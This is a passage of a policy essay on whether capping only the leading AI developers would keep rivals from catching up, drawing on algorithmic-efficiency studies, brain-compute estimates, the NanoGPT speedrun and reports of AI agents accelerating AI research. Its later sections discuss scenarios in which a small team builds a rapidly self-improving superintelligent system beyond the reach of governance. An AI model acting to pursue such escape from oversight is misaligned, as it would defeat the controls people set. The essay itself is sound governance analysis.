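Every figure so far comes from years in which leading developers were advancing the frontier. The figures still partly apply to a cap, because catch-up studies measure progress toward fixed targets, such as a score of 20, and a frozen frontier is also a fixed target. But in those years the frontier soon moved past each target, while under a cap trailing developers would be aiming at the same one for as long as it took to reach it.

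Savings seem to come fastest soon after somebody first reaches a capability. In Roodman and Bye's data, the cost of reaching a new level fell 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, which would explain part of the slowdown. But there are signs of a slowdown in training compute too. Of the nine score levels in Scher's data with more than two record-setting models, the three he could follow for longest, over more than two years, have the slowest rates, from 8.6-fold to 16-fold a year. Over longer periods, the rates are lower still. The cost of reaching GPT-2's level fell 1.9-fold a year, if the essay's division of the savings is right. Ho and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best image-recognition system of 2012, which is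 less than twofold a year.

The compute needed falls quickly at first partly because the first model to reach a level often uses more than it needs. Leading developers are racing, and would rather use too much compute than come second. Mertens and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, the top scorer in their data, used compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models typically did. If a cap stopped the leaders just after a run like that, trailing developers could quickly close part of the gap by avoiding the waste, but this would be a one-time gain.

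After that, progress would depend on new ideas, which tend to get harder to find. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains AI researchers have already used up: deleting duplicate text from the training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text. Big ideas also arrive irregularly. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the move to the Transformer accounts for 72 percent of the measured efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale, and correcting the balance of model size and training text accounts for most of the rest. A cap would fail much sooner than the average rate suggests if it began just before the next idea of that size, and might last much longer if it began just after.

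The old targets may also overstate how much progress would slow under a cap. Hardly anyone in 2024 needed to reproduce GPT-2 with less compute, because much better models were available. If a cap froze the frontier, the last models before it would remain the best in the world, and everyone behind would have a strong reason to reproduce them with less compute. The leaders might also turn to efficiency, since they could no longer compete on capability, and some of what they learned would spread.

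For a rough estimate of how much a slowdown could matter, suppose the compute needed to match the frozen frontier initially falls 20-fold a year. Suppose also that this rate slows in the same proportion as the decline in Roodman and Bye's prices, so that the logarithm of the annual reduction factor drops to 36 percent of its value every two years. The total reduction would then never exceed about 340-fold. A developer with a hundredth of the leaders' compute would draw level after 3 years, instead of 1.5 without the slowdown. A developer with a ten-thousandth would never draw level through better methods alone. If its budget also bought 1.3 times as much compute each year as the year before, it would take about 13 years.

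Catching up is also only the first part of overtaking. After that, a trailing developer would have no stronger model to copy and would have to advance the frontier itself, using much less compute than the leaders used. Its progress would probably be slower than when it was catching up.

### How the range of estimates affects the overtaking time

The table applies the formula for catching up with a stopped leader to the main estimates. The calculation assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls at a constant rate and that the trailing developer's own compute does not grow.

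| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Years to close a 100-fold gap | Years to close a 10,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13 times | Ho and colleagues' rate after Whitfill's first-pass correction | 38 | 75 |
| 2 times | Low end of both Epoch AI's and Scher's ranges | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 | 4.0 |
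| 60 times | Scher's weighted average | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 200 times | High end of Scher's range | 0.9 | 1.7 |

Catch-up time depends on the logarithm of the rate, so disagreement among the high estimates matters much less than disagreement among the low ones. For a developer with a hundredth of the leaders' compute, using Scher's average of 60 instead of his median of 16 shortens catch-up by only about half a year. Using 10 instead of 2 shortens it by more than four and a half years, and by more than nine for a developer with a ten-thousandth of the leaders' compute. A government deciding whether a leader-only cap would provide enough time should therefore care most about how slow catch-up might become once the leaders have stopped, but the existing data are least informative about that.

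Only the 13 percent figure would make such a cap last for decades against a well-funded rival, and that figure rests on a single mismatch between two estimates of β. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 10 each year, or falls faster at first and then slows as in the rough calculation, the rival closes a hundredfold gap in about two to four years. A university group would need anywhere from about two years to well over ten to catch up, depending mainly on whether the compute needed keeps falling after the first few years.

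## How little compute could become enough

The overtaking times above assume that if a method saves the leaders two-thirds of their compute, it saves a university group the same share. Some methods work about equally well at every size, but the Transformer seems to save a far larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones. If most progress is like that, a developer with a small budget gains less than the leaders, even when everyone reads the same papers.

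### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Compute-equivalent gain has so far been a single number, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats it as a function of scale. If training with an old method on C operations gives the same result as training with a new method on C / f(C) operations, the gain at that scale is f(C). If f(C) is 3 for every C, everyone needs only a third as much compute with the new method. If it is 3 at 10^18 operations and 300 at 10^24, the new method helps a student modestly and a large laboratory far more.

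The paper comes mostly from a group at MIT, which wanted to know what had produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. The group began with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards. It swapped one component at a time for an alternative and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. A newer way of encoding each word's position in the text cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a better rule for updating the parameters cut it by 1.67. The largest reduction, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network at a stable size.

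The individual savings, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, should have come to 21.7 if multiplied together. But a model with all of the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. The paper compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so swapping engines overstates how much engines have improved. Published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting up text, and networks that use only some of their parts at a time (mixture of experts) bring the small-scale total to about 76. That leaves a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

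The group then trained Transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. An LSTM reads a text one piece at a time and carries a summary forward, while a Transformer compares all the pieces with one another. After the group subtracted the part of the loss that no model can avoid, the Transformer's loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) and the LSTM's to C^(−0.067), where C is training compute. These exponents imply that the Transformer's compute advantage grows about 2.4-fold each time its compute grows tenfold. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at a fairly poor level of performance and 29-fold at a better one.

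Extended to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the curves give a 352-fold gain from switching from LSTMs to early Transformers. Correcting the balance between model size and training text multiplies that gain by 3.7, and all other changes multiply it by 2.6, for a reconstructed total of about 3,360-fold. The first two changes, which both matter more in larger runs, account for 1,309-fold of the total, or 88 percent on a logarithmic scale (ln 1,309 / ln 3,360).

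These results come from very small models. The final experiments took three days on eight older graphics chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the extrapolation heroic because it runs about five powers of ten beyond the experiments, and the way gains depend on scale may change over that range. In the original paper's sensitivity test, the researchers made the gap between the two exponents a quarter smaller or larger while keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 operations. The total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of it.

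The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers took years to learn how to scale Transformers well and nobody has put similar effort into LSTMs. And the group measured loss, which may miss much of the effect of better data. A forum comment, *I don't think it helps support the idea that it's data*, argues that data quality is especially likely to affect performance on actual tasks. For these reasons, the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

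### What this means for a stopped frontier

While leaders keep enlarging their training runs, an old invention can look like continuing algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency rises by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two relative to ordinary Transformers. This kind of progress would stop if the leaders stopped enlarging their runs.

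Forethought quantifies this using an earlier version of the paper. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold as compute grew along its actual path, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 operations. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 7 and 13 months respectively, or grew 3.3-fold and 1.9-fold a year. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the single switch to Transformers, which can't be repeated.

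This is a good reason to doubt that the older threefold figure would hold under a cap, but a weaker objection to the faster catch-up rates measured since 2023. GPT-4 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain why later models reached its score with about 150 times less compute. Better data, training on other models' outputs and longer reasoning are more likely explanations.

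A new invention as important as the Transformer would also greatly reduce the compute trailing developers need to catch up. If the leaders had stopped while still using LSTMs, after a run of 10^25 operations, and the MIT group's curves held at that scale, a Transformer would match the result with about 4 × 10^21 operations, a saving of more than 2,000-fold. If the leaders had stopped at 10^20, the saving would have been only about 90-fold. When a new method improves faster with scale than the old one, it saves the most compute in matching the largest models.

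A developer that counts as small can still have a lot of compute. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 10^15 operations a second at best, and training might use 40 percent of that. A university group with 150 of them could then perform about 5 × 10^23 operations in three months, well above the 2023 level in the paper's extrapolation. Such a group already gets most of the Transformer's benefit. It would miss out on methods that start to help only in runs many times larger than its own.

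### What small developers do gain

*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by Jack Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago, distinguishes compute-dependent innovations, which help in large training runs but do little or even harm in small ones, from compute-independent innovations, which help at every size. From published results, the group estimates gains of 20 to 50-fold for the Transformer and 7 to 11-fold for mixture of experts, both compute-dependent. The compute-independent innovations it studied gave at most about 1.7-fold each. In the essay *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), a member of the group, estimates that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain.

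The group also tested several innovations on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, training each for 50,000 steps. With three compute-independent improvements, the smaller model reached the unimproved model's final loss after about 14,400 steps, an efficiency gain of 3.5. Two compute-dependent changes, which simplify how the model compares words, lowered efficiency in the smaller model (gains of 0.67 and 0.52) but only slightly in the larger one (0.93 and 0.96).

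That fits the classification, but the gain from the three compute-independent improvements was 3.5 in the smaller model and only 1.8 in the larger one. This suggests that they aren't independent of compute and that they help small developers more than large ones, though two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. Sanderson's group concludes that restrictions on hardware would slow progress without stopping it, and that the largest gains would be reduced most.

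In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested more broadly how much published work helps a developer with little compute. They took a published model design and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained combinations of them using up to 10^19 operations. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold over the period, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. Together they raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a hundredth of the leaders' compute would need about 10 years to catch up with a frontier that had stopped advancing, and one with a ten-thousandth would need about 20.

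These times are probably too long, because Patel and Han didn't test training on text generated by other models or any training after the first stage. They say that many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. They also used only public datasets and designs, so anybody can get the gains they measured. The gains from better data may be larger for small models, which have less capacity to spare for low-quality text. Forethought cites research showing that filtering the training text helps in small runs but can become counterproductive in very large ones.

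Reinforcement learning may favor large models instead. A model must sometimes succeed at a task to learn from success, and a weak model may never do so. According to Forethought, several studies report that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones, so some capabilities may need a minimum model size with current methods. Forethought calls the evidence suggestive, and nobody has published a curve for reinforcement learning like the one for the Transformer.

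### When more compute buys little

A leader can gain more than anyone else from every new method and still end up only slightly ahead. That is the argument of *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, whose three authors also worked on the paper about scale dependence. Gundlach and colleagues start from a published formula for the loss of a well-trained language model:

L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

Loss here is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. The 1.7 stands for the unpredictability of human text, which no model can remove. Only the second term shrinks with compute, and it shrinks slowly. A run of 10^24 operations brings the loss to 1.90, and a run a hundred times larger brings it to 1.80.

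Whether 0.1 is a small difference depends on the task. Fogelson and colleagues use a simple approximation for the chance of getting T tokens in a row right, e^(−T × (L − 1.7)). It treats the tokens as independent, which they are not in practice, but it shows how small differences add up. The table combines this approximation with the loss formula.

| Training compute | Loss above 1.7 | 1 token right | 10 in a row | 30 in a row |
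|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 0.10 | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 10^24 | 0.20 | 82% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 10^22 | 0.42 | 66% | 1.6% | 0.0004% |

The developer with 10^24 operations is close behind the leader on single tokens, but the leader succeeds more than 20 times as often on runs of thirty tokens. Gundlach and colleagues find a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where the leader's advantage lasts longer when a task requires more correct answers in a row.

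Models trained with less compute therefore come close to the best ones soonest on short, easy tasks. But a cap at tool level is mainly meant to prevent autonomous agents, which have to get through long chains of steps without a fatal mistake. If the leaders stopped just short of building such agents, a trailing developer's model could have almost as low a loss as theirs and still be much worse at long tasks. The developer would need as much effective compute as the leaders to match them, so diminishing returns would not shorten the times given by the overtaking formula. Repeated attempts can help where a computer can check the result. A model that succeeds 13 percent of the time has a 75 percent chance of at least one success in ten independent tries.

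Diminishing returns also slow a developer that has caught up. With this formula, halving the remaining error takes about 90 times as much effective compute, according to Fogelson and colleagues. If effective compute triples each year, that takes about four more years. A trailing developer might pass a stopped leader on schedule and still take years to build anything clearly better, unless it found a method that changed the formula.

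The evidence that performance is converging is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models within a fixed price range for users had rapidly closed in on the best models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. But the price users pay doesn't measure the cost of training. When they compared models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing. They also doubt that their argument applies to reinforcement learning or to training on text that models generate themselves, because their formula describes models that imitate a fixed body of human writing, and these newer methods change what the models learn.

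Scale-dependent methods delay convergence on measures with an upper limit but don't prevent it, because the proof by Fogelson and colleagues holds however fast the leader grows, as long as some progress reaches the small developer. Gundlach and colleagues call the period before convergence a "governance window", when only a few large organizations have the most capable models and rules can target them. After that, they think restricting total compute may no longer be enough, and governments may have to consider regulating data, algorithms and research breakthroughs.

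### What the human brain suggests about the minimum

Extrapolating from language models can't show how far the compute needed might eventually fall. The human brain is independent evidence, because it reaches human-level ability with a limited amount of computation. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares four ways of estimating that amount, informed by consultations with more than 30 experts. One of them adds up the signals that pass between neurons, with an allowance for learning, and gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to do tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software.

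If a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 in its first thirty years (a little under 10^9 seconds), by which time a person may have learned physics or how to run a company. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. If both estimates are right, R1's training used about four times as much compute as a brain uses by age thirty, and any abilities R1 still lacked compared with a person were missing because of its methods and data.

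The 10^24 figure is also the limit on training runs in the draft treaty on superintelligence described earlier. If somebody found a learning method as efficient as the brain's, a developer could train a system with human-level ability without breaking that limit. The university group with 150 chips would need about six months to train such a system.

This estimate is very uncertain, however. Carlsmith's range for neural signaling alone gives 10^22 to 10^26 operations over thirty years. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 operations a second, or 10^21 to 10^37 over thirty years. The highest figures are mostly for simulating the brain in fine physical detail, which is probably unnecessary to match its abilities.

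Evolution shaped the newborn brain's structure, its drives and the way it learns, and a count of compute that begins at birth leaves out that process. How much this matters is disputed. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far less than the parameters of a large language model, and only part of it concerns the brain. Evolution therefore can't have passed on much detailed knowledge. But it may have passed on an excellent learning method, the result of selection among countless variations over hundreds of millions of years. Developers might need an enormous search of their own to find one as good.

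Even if the 10^24 figure is correct, it shows only that such a method can exist. Nobody knows the brain's learning algorithm, and the estimate can't be used to predict when anyone will discover it or whether it would run well on ordinary chips. The figure also isn't a minimum, because brains had to be made of cells that grow and need food, and had to fit through a birth canal, while engineers work under different constraints. On this estimate, human-level ability probably doesn't require more training compute than developers already use, and it may require much less.

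### Could a new kind of AI run on a single gaming card?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks somebody will find a method that needs far less compute. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he defends a scenario in which a small team with very little compute builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. Most AI safety researchers now dismiss this scenario.

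Byrnes starts from the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he regards as a single, largely uniform learning algorithm that starts out random and learns everything from vision to mathematics. The design must be fairly simple, because it fits in the genome and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet the same design, unmodified, let people invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a simple, undiscovered algorithm much more powerful than language models. He guesses that human-level AI working at human speed will need something like one consumer gaming card, for training as well as use. He expects the algorithm to be found by researchers who experiment with toy models and publish openly.

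A gaming card does roughly 10^14 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^21 in a year. At Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's compute, the card would need about 300 years to match what a person's brain does in thirty. Byrnes's guess can hold only if the brain's compute is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range or the new method learns from much less experience than a person does. The guess isn't absurd, but it needs much more support than the observation that brains are efficient.

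Several replies to Byrnes dispute the claim that a simple and much better algorithm exists. One commenter points out that researchers have developed several alternatives to the Transformer that match it without substantially beating it, and thinks this suggests that all of them face the same bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another answers that the bottleneck could come from the general approach these designs share, so a different approach might avoid it. Others doubt that the brain's algorithm is so simple, or that the cortex is what sets people apart from language models. The missing ingredient might instead lie in older parts of the brain, in which case developers could add it to a language model without starting over.

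One objection is that if such a method existed, someone would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but he points to valuable ideas that people could have had much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. A skeptical commenter replies that neuroscience is an old field that still hasn't identified the brain's core algorithm, and sees no good reason to expect a breakthrough in the next five or ten years. Another commenter does see a reason, because compute has only recently become cheap enough for many people to experiment at the scale of a human lifetime. This commenter puts the cost of 3 × 10^23 operations, perhaps roughly a lifetime's worth, at about $200,000 in 2025 and expects it to fall to around $30,000 within five years. Even so, the commenter thinks such considerations alone should not raise the chance of human-level AI within ten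 years above about 25 percent.

Byrnes also argued that language models get their power almost entirely from imitating human text and would therefore not get far beyond existing human knowledge. That part of his case now looks weaker, since reinforcement learning, which lets models learn from results as well as from examples, has driven much of the recent progress. But even if language models keep improving, a method that needs much less compute could still exist, and language models might even help someone find it.

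A discovery like this would pose a different problem for a cap than gradual catch-up does. When developers improve steadily, a government can see which ones are getting close and has time to extend its rules to them. If Byrnes is right, the first system beyond tool level might come from someone who had never been close to the frontier, using hardware that no proposed compute limit covers. One commenter concluded that AI governance would then have little to offer, and that people would have to learn how to make such systems safe before anyone built one.

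## Whether research on better algorithms would continue under a cap

Whether algorithms would keep improving under a cap depends on what the research requires, both for small efficiency gains and for a breakthrough of the kind Byrnes expects. If it requires frontier-sized data centers and the people who run them, stopping the leaders would also stop most of the progress that might let others pass them. If a few chips are enough, that progress could continue without the leaders.

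### What 36 past innovations cost

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed 36 pre-training methods that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, including methods those models took over from their predecessors. He chose these models because they were among the best open models when they appeared and both companies had described their training in detail. For each method, he found the paper that introduced it, added up the computing operations used for every model in its experiments, and worked out how powerful the researchers' hardware was.

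Some methods need powerful hardware but few operations. ZeRO, which spreads a model's memory needs over many chips, took almost no computation to test, but its developers needed hardware about as powerful as 50 H100 chips. Most of the famous inventions needed neither powerful hardware nor many operations. All the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations, on one machine with eight chips of that time. A single H100, kept 40 percent busy, could repeat them in a little over a day. FlashAttention, from 2022, makes Transformers faster by moving less data in and out of a chip's memory. Its experiments took about 6 × 10^20 operations, or 18 days' work for one H100.

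Barnett then counted how many of the 36 methods researchers could still have developed under various caps. They could have developed about half if training runs had been capped at the number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2 (roughly 2 × 10^21), and also about half with a limit of eight H100s. A quarter of the methods needed a negligible number of operations, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and nobody has to train a whole model to check the result. Barnett concludes that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow research on algorithms in rival states, which already have enough hardware for it.

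Barnett was considering universal compute caps, but his figures also show what a developer with little money could do under a leader-only cap. In about nine hours, a university group with 150 H100s could perform as many operations as it took to train GPT-2. By Barnett's figures, the group could have developed more than half of the methods.

That may not last. Among methods that needed more than a trivial amount of computation, the number of operations used to develop a new method grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the power of the hardware grew about 2.1-fold. Falling chip prices can't fully explain either increase. If both trends continue to 2028, the median method will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s. The university group would then need more than six months of computing for a typical paper. However, researchers with more hardware tend to run bigger experiments, so part of the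 growth may not have been necessary for the research.

### What the published papers leave out

Barnett's count covers only successful methods. If nine out of ten ideas fail after using about as much compute as the one that works, finding a method takes ten times the compute its paper reports. The Transformer would still fit within a GPT-2-sized compute budget, but FlashAttention would not. The count also leaves out later work to confirm that a method still helps in large models, which can take far more compute than the original experiments. It excludes unpublished discoveries from closed laboratories and all methods used after pre-training, including reinforcement learning.

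Most of these omissions lead to an underestimate of the compute that research needs. However, Barnett's figures come from years when leading laboratories had compute to spare. Researchers with a fixed allowance would need less, because they would run smaller experiments, give up on bad ideas sooner and look for methods that suit small models.

The lack of large-scale tests matters less under a frozen frontier than it seems to. A leader preparing a run of 10^26 operations has to know that a new method works at that size, but a trailing developer whose largest run is 5 × 10^23 operations only has to know that it works at the smaller size, which it can test on its own machines.

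A more serious problem is that the count weights every method equally. Losing half of the methods could mean losing much more or much less than half of the progress. The Transformer, which has probably saved more compute than most of the others put together, would have fit well under either cap.

### Why so many advances came from rich laboratories

Leading laboratories behave as though experiments need a lot of compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only 9.6 percent went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models.

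The share was also small at two much poorer Chinese companies, whose stock market filings made the comparison possible. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over a year, with 22.6 percent going to final runs. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, spent $216 million, with 12.3 percent going to final runs. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably made up a larger share of computing operations, because experiments usually leave chips idle more of the time. Even so, both companies had a small fraction of OpenAI's budget and evidently thought most of it should go to work other than final runs.

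Rich laboratories also have a strong record of discovery. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models, the scaling laws that relate a model's size and data to its performance, and reasoning models. It gives two reasons to expect this to continue. Rich laboratories can test whether an idea works at scale, and they can pay for the best people. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

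A cap would affect discoveries that depend on talented people differently from those that depend on money. Google's researchers invented the Transformer with eight chips that any university could have bought, so Google mainly contributed talented people with time to think. Finding scaling laws did need money, because it meant training models of many sizes. Poorer laboratories also make discoveries. DeepSeek devised a more efficient way for a model to keep track of earlier text, and a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of compute may even encourage laboratories to try risky new algorithms, because a failed attempt costs a frontier laboratory much more.

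The effect of a leader-only cap on research could therefore depend heavily on how lawmakers wrote it. If it limited only the size of training runs, or the capability of finished models, most of OpenAI's research computing, including its work on efficiency, could stay legal. If it also barred the leaders from capabilities research, some of their researchers would probably move to firms it did not cover. Those firms would have compute to work with. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, but it estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably have less than half of the world's total. Other owners use much of the rest for other work today, but a leader-only cap would not stop them from using it for experiments.

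### A forecast for slower growth in compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modeled what happens to AI progress if experiments really are the bottleneck. They measured progress by the time horizon, a statistic from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a system completes half the time. The model has two equations:

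Y = F(A × C) and dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the methods and E is the compute for experiments. In the first equation, the time horizon depends on effective compute. In the second, λ measures how much extra experiments help and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

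Whitfill and his co-authors applied this to OpenAI's spending plans, under which growth in compute slows after about 2028. Systems would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029, as the old trend implied. They would reach 80 percent reliability on those tasks seven years later than the trend implies. Adding human researchers to the model changed little, since halving the growth in compute still slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent.

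Part of the theory was checked on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which comes in several sizes built with much the same methods. As expected, the time horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, though the line flattened somewhat at the top. Allowing for the flattening increased the estimated delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

The forecast's dates already look too late. It started from a time horizon that doubled every seven months, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now reports a doubling about every 3.6 months. The link between experiments and progress is still useful for thinking about a cap. In the model, the long-run rate of progress depends on how fast experiment compute grows, not on how much of it there is. Taking the leaders out of research would slow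 progress, but it could eventually return to its old rate if trailing developers' compute grew as fast as the leaders' had.

Research on better algorithms might not continue at the same pace under a cap. Whitfill and his co-authors use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. Chips have recently improved by 49 percent a year for the same money. If trailing developers' budgets stayed flat and their compute grew only at that rate, their methods would become 1.46 times as efficient each year (1.49^0.95), rather than three times. A developer with a hundredth of the leaders' compute would then need about 6 years to catch up with a stopped frontier, instead of 3.1, and one with a ten-thousandth would need about 12. If trailing developers also doubled their spending every year, a hundredfold gap would close in a little over two years. These figures leave out the first few years after the freeze, when progress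 would be faster if the leaders kept doing research and slower if they stopped.

The model also assumes that experiment compute is the only input to research. This rules out AI systems speeding up progress by supplying more and better researchers.

### A race on eight chips

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives some idea of what people can achieve on little hardware. Contestants race to train a copy of the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, on eight H100s until its loss on a collection of web text falls to 3.28. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the starting point in 2024 was 45 minutes, with code by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The record was down to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes and 20 seconds later that year. In June 2026 it was 77.34 seconds, according to a post by Yiping Wang in Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026).

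This is a 35-fold improvement in about two years, and most of it comes from doing fewer operations rather than doing more of them per second. An attempt at the current record costs 26 to 52 cents if each chip costs $1.50 to $3 an hour, the range Denain and Wu assume for a similar chip. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records.

However, progress has slowed since January 2025, with the time falling only about 1.8-fold a year. Contestants made most of the early gains by applying methods others had already published. Of the 31-fold improvement up to March 2026, borrowed methods account for a factor of 6.7, adapted ones for 3 and new inventions for only 1.6. If the rest of the field had stopped publishing in 2024, the record today would probably be several minutes. But when contestants ran out of methods to borrow, they kept setting records by relying more on new ideas, which produced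 a third of the records from January 2025 to March 2026, compared with one of the first twenty.

Muon, a new rule for updating a model's parameters during training, came out of the contest and also worked on large models. Anyone could try it in the contest for a few dollars, and two well-funded Chinese laboratories adopted it. Zhipu AI used it in GLM-4.5, and Moonshot AI used a version of it in Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, some 8,000 times as many as the contest's model. But many of the more recent gains exist only in the contest's shared code, and some may not help a model thousands of times larger.

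AI agents have also begun to set records. Four of the records up to March 2026 credit both an agent and a person. One of these agents found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which no human contestant had spotted. Recursive, a company that uses AI to improve AI, set the June record. In a related contest, the goal is to use as few training steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which commercially available coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic ran about 10,000 experiments and beat the best human result of 2,990 steps, reaching 2,930.

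The 2 percent gain is small, but the experiments took only about 14,000 chip-hours. The university group's 150 chips could supply that in four days, and the agents did not need an unreleased model.

### When AI does the research

AI systems now do much more of the work at the leading laboratories. Over eleven weeks from August 2026, METR staff interviewed Anthropic's researchers and studied its internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, the estimated speedup is a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR guesses that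 AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck that would keep progress from speeding up further, but that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is among the redacted parts. That analysis would have been one of the most useful pieces of evidence for assessing a cap.

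Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that research labor and experiment compute matter about equally, so that progress in methods grows with the square root of labor. If experiments were a complete bottleneck, more labor would achieve nothing. Training compute also improves models, and its growth hasn't sped up, so for capabilities to improve twice as fast, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. That would take four to nine times as much research labor. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra puts the present figure at around ten, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

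Tadepalli (2026) estimates in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI itself explains less than half of that acceleration. His estimate accounts for the strong reason a company has to buy more compute for experiments when its researchers get faster. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, and he thinks the result favors limits on research compute.

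Tadepalli's formula also gives a rough idea of how well AI agents doing research could make up for a shortage of chips. With the same labor and a hundredth of the experiment compute, a trailing developer would make progress at about an eighth of the leaders' rate. To match their rate, it would need 43 times their labor. A university might one day supply that much labor by running AI agents, though it could not hire that many people.

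Agents need compute too, and are currently expensive. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At that rate, ten academics would spend $6 million in a year of 250 working days. Agents also still often fail. In October, they completed an estimated 46 percent of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 percent. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. In September, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

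### Freezing the frontier before or after research agents spread

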